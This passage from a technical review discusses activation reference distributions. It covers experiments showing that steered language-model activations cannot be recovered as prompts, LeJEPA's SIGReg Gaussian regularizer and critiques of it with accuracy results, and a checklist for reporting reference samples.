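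The experiments give more evidence about how far steered activations are from those that prompts produce. They covered three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, two kinds of steering vector and ten prompts for each kind. An algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position and kept the one whose activation matched before moving to the next position. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token of every steered one. Results were similar for a model with weights rounded to 4 bits. The algorithm assumes that the unknown prompt has the same length as the original, so it can't rule out longer prompts. Adding examples of the steered behaviour to the prompt didn't help, and more examples made the activations less similar to the steered ones.

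When Mishra and colleagues chose the nearest available token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, so a steered activation is better described as the original activation plus an offset than as an imitation of another prompt's activation. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a prompt's activation could come to a steered one without matching it.

### Training a network towards a chosen distribution

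Developers could also choose a reference distribution in advance and train the network to produce activations that follow it. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) does this for image encoders, which turn an image into a vector called an embedding. The encoder is trained so that the embedding of one view of an image, such as a crop, predicts the embedding of another view. A network could succeed at this task by giving every image the same embedding, a failure called collapse. LeJEPA prevents this with a second loss term, SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction.

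One argument for this target concerns linear probes. When a probe is fitted by ordinary least squares, the total variance of its estimated weights is proportional to the sum of 1/λᵢ over the covariance eigenvalues. For a fixed total variance of the activations, this sum is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal. For example, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while 1.5 and 0.5 give 2.67. For predictors based on nearby examples, Balestriero and LeCun derive the Gaussian shape as well.

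Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that another part of the case, about a probe's bias, considers only the worst possible task, whereas natural tasks have structure and may benefit from unequal variances. They also found that SIGReg doesn't achieve its target. On a dataset of small images, the participation ratio of LeJEPA's 64-dimensional embeddings was 22.6 after 40 passes through the training data and 40.0 after 200, short of the target's 64.

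SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and tests whether each projection looks like a standard Gaussian. Given unlimited data and directions, only embeddings that follow the target distribution, a multivariate standard Gaussian, would pass. The test is weak with small batches, because most random projections look Gaussian anyway and sampling noise makes even a perfect Gaussian look uneven. For example, a batch of 256 samples from the target has a participation ratio of about 51, close to the 48 of embeddings that vary equally in only 48 directions.

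To measure this weakness, Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of 256 embeddings that were confined to a subspace but had the lowest SIGReg value they could find. The test accepted all the batches confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. Adding more random directions didn't help. With 1,024 embeddings per batch, the test rejected the 48-dimensional ones.

The two training terms also conflict. The prediction term penalizes disagreement between views of the same image, and the penalty grows with the square of the embedding's length. Training can reduce this penalty by giving shorter embeddings to ambiguous images, whose views disagree most. Because ambiguous images tend to lie between classes, an embedding's length then depends on its direction, whereas the two are independent in a Gaussian with equal variances.

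Das and Chaudhari tested whether enforcing this independence is useful. They replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them, plus an optional third penalty on dependence between length and direction. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on a 100-class image collection, averaged over three training runs.

| Training term | Accuracy |
|---|---|
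| SIGReg | 78.92% |
| Length, angle and independence | 79.98% |
| Length and angle only | 81.00% |

Accuracy was higher when the embeddings' lengths and angles matched the Gaussian's more closely, but also enforcing independence lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The final version of the method, PolarReg, therefore omits this constraint. In this version, an embedding's length also helps identify images from outside the training domain.

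Other papers propose different targets. *UR-JEPA* (2026) uses a target with a chosen intrinsic dimension, arguing that a Gaussian fills every dimension even if the data have a lower-dimensional structure. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) gives each cluster its own target, a ball filled evenly with points, instead of fitting one Gaussian to all the data.

Even if SIGReg made the embeddings perfectly Gaussian, their distribution would still depend on the inputs. *Var-JEPA* (2026) notes that SIGReg acts on the aggregated distribution of embeddings. The Gaussian target therefore describes all the training images together. Embeddings of ferret images alone would occupy only part of it, and those of a new collection could have any mean and covariance. The benefit is that the reference distribution is known and has a simple formula, as long as the mix of inputs stays the same.

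### What to report about a reference sample

No choice of reference is neutral, so a study should describe its sample in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The GLP training data are a useful example.

| Item to report | Luo and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|
| Source and amount of text | 1 billion tokens from FineWeb |
| Maximum length | 2,048 tokens per document |
| Token positions | all except the BOS token |
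| Layer | layer 7 of Llama 1B, layer 15 of Llama 8B |
| Version of the model | base |
| Preprocessing | each coordinate standardized |

A study should also report the number of documents, because tokens from the same document aren't independent. It should report the prompts and sampling settings for a model's own outputs, the dates and any filtering for deployment traffic, and the share of each language for multilingual samples.

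A study should report both the distance between two samples from the same source and the distance to a sample from another reasonable source, to show how much the reference distribution depends on the choice of text. If the main result is a ranking or a detection rate, repeating it with the second source's mean and covariance is a better check than comparing the two sources' effective dimensions, which can match even when the activations vary along different directions.

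Such comparisons should use the same number of activations in each group. Godoy Ortiz removed 8% of the sentences about increasingly specific phrases as a quality check, which left groups of unequal size. The share of layers showing the expected reduction in volume fell from 98% to 66%. Trimming every group to 12 sentences raised the share to 97%, so the drop came almost entirely from the unequal sample sizes.
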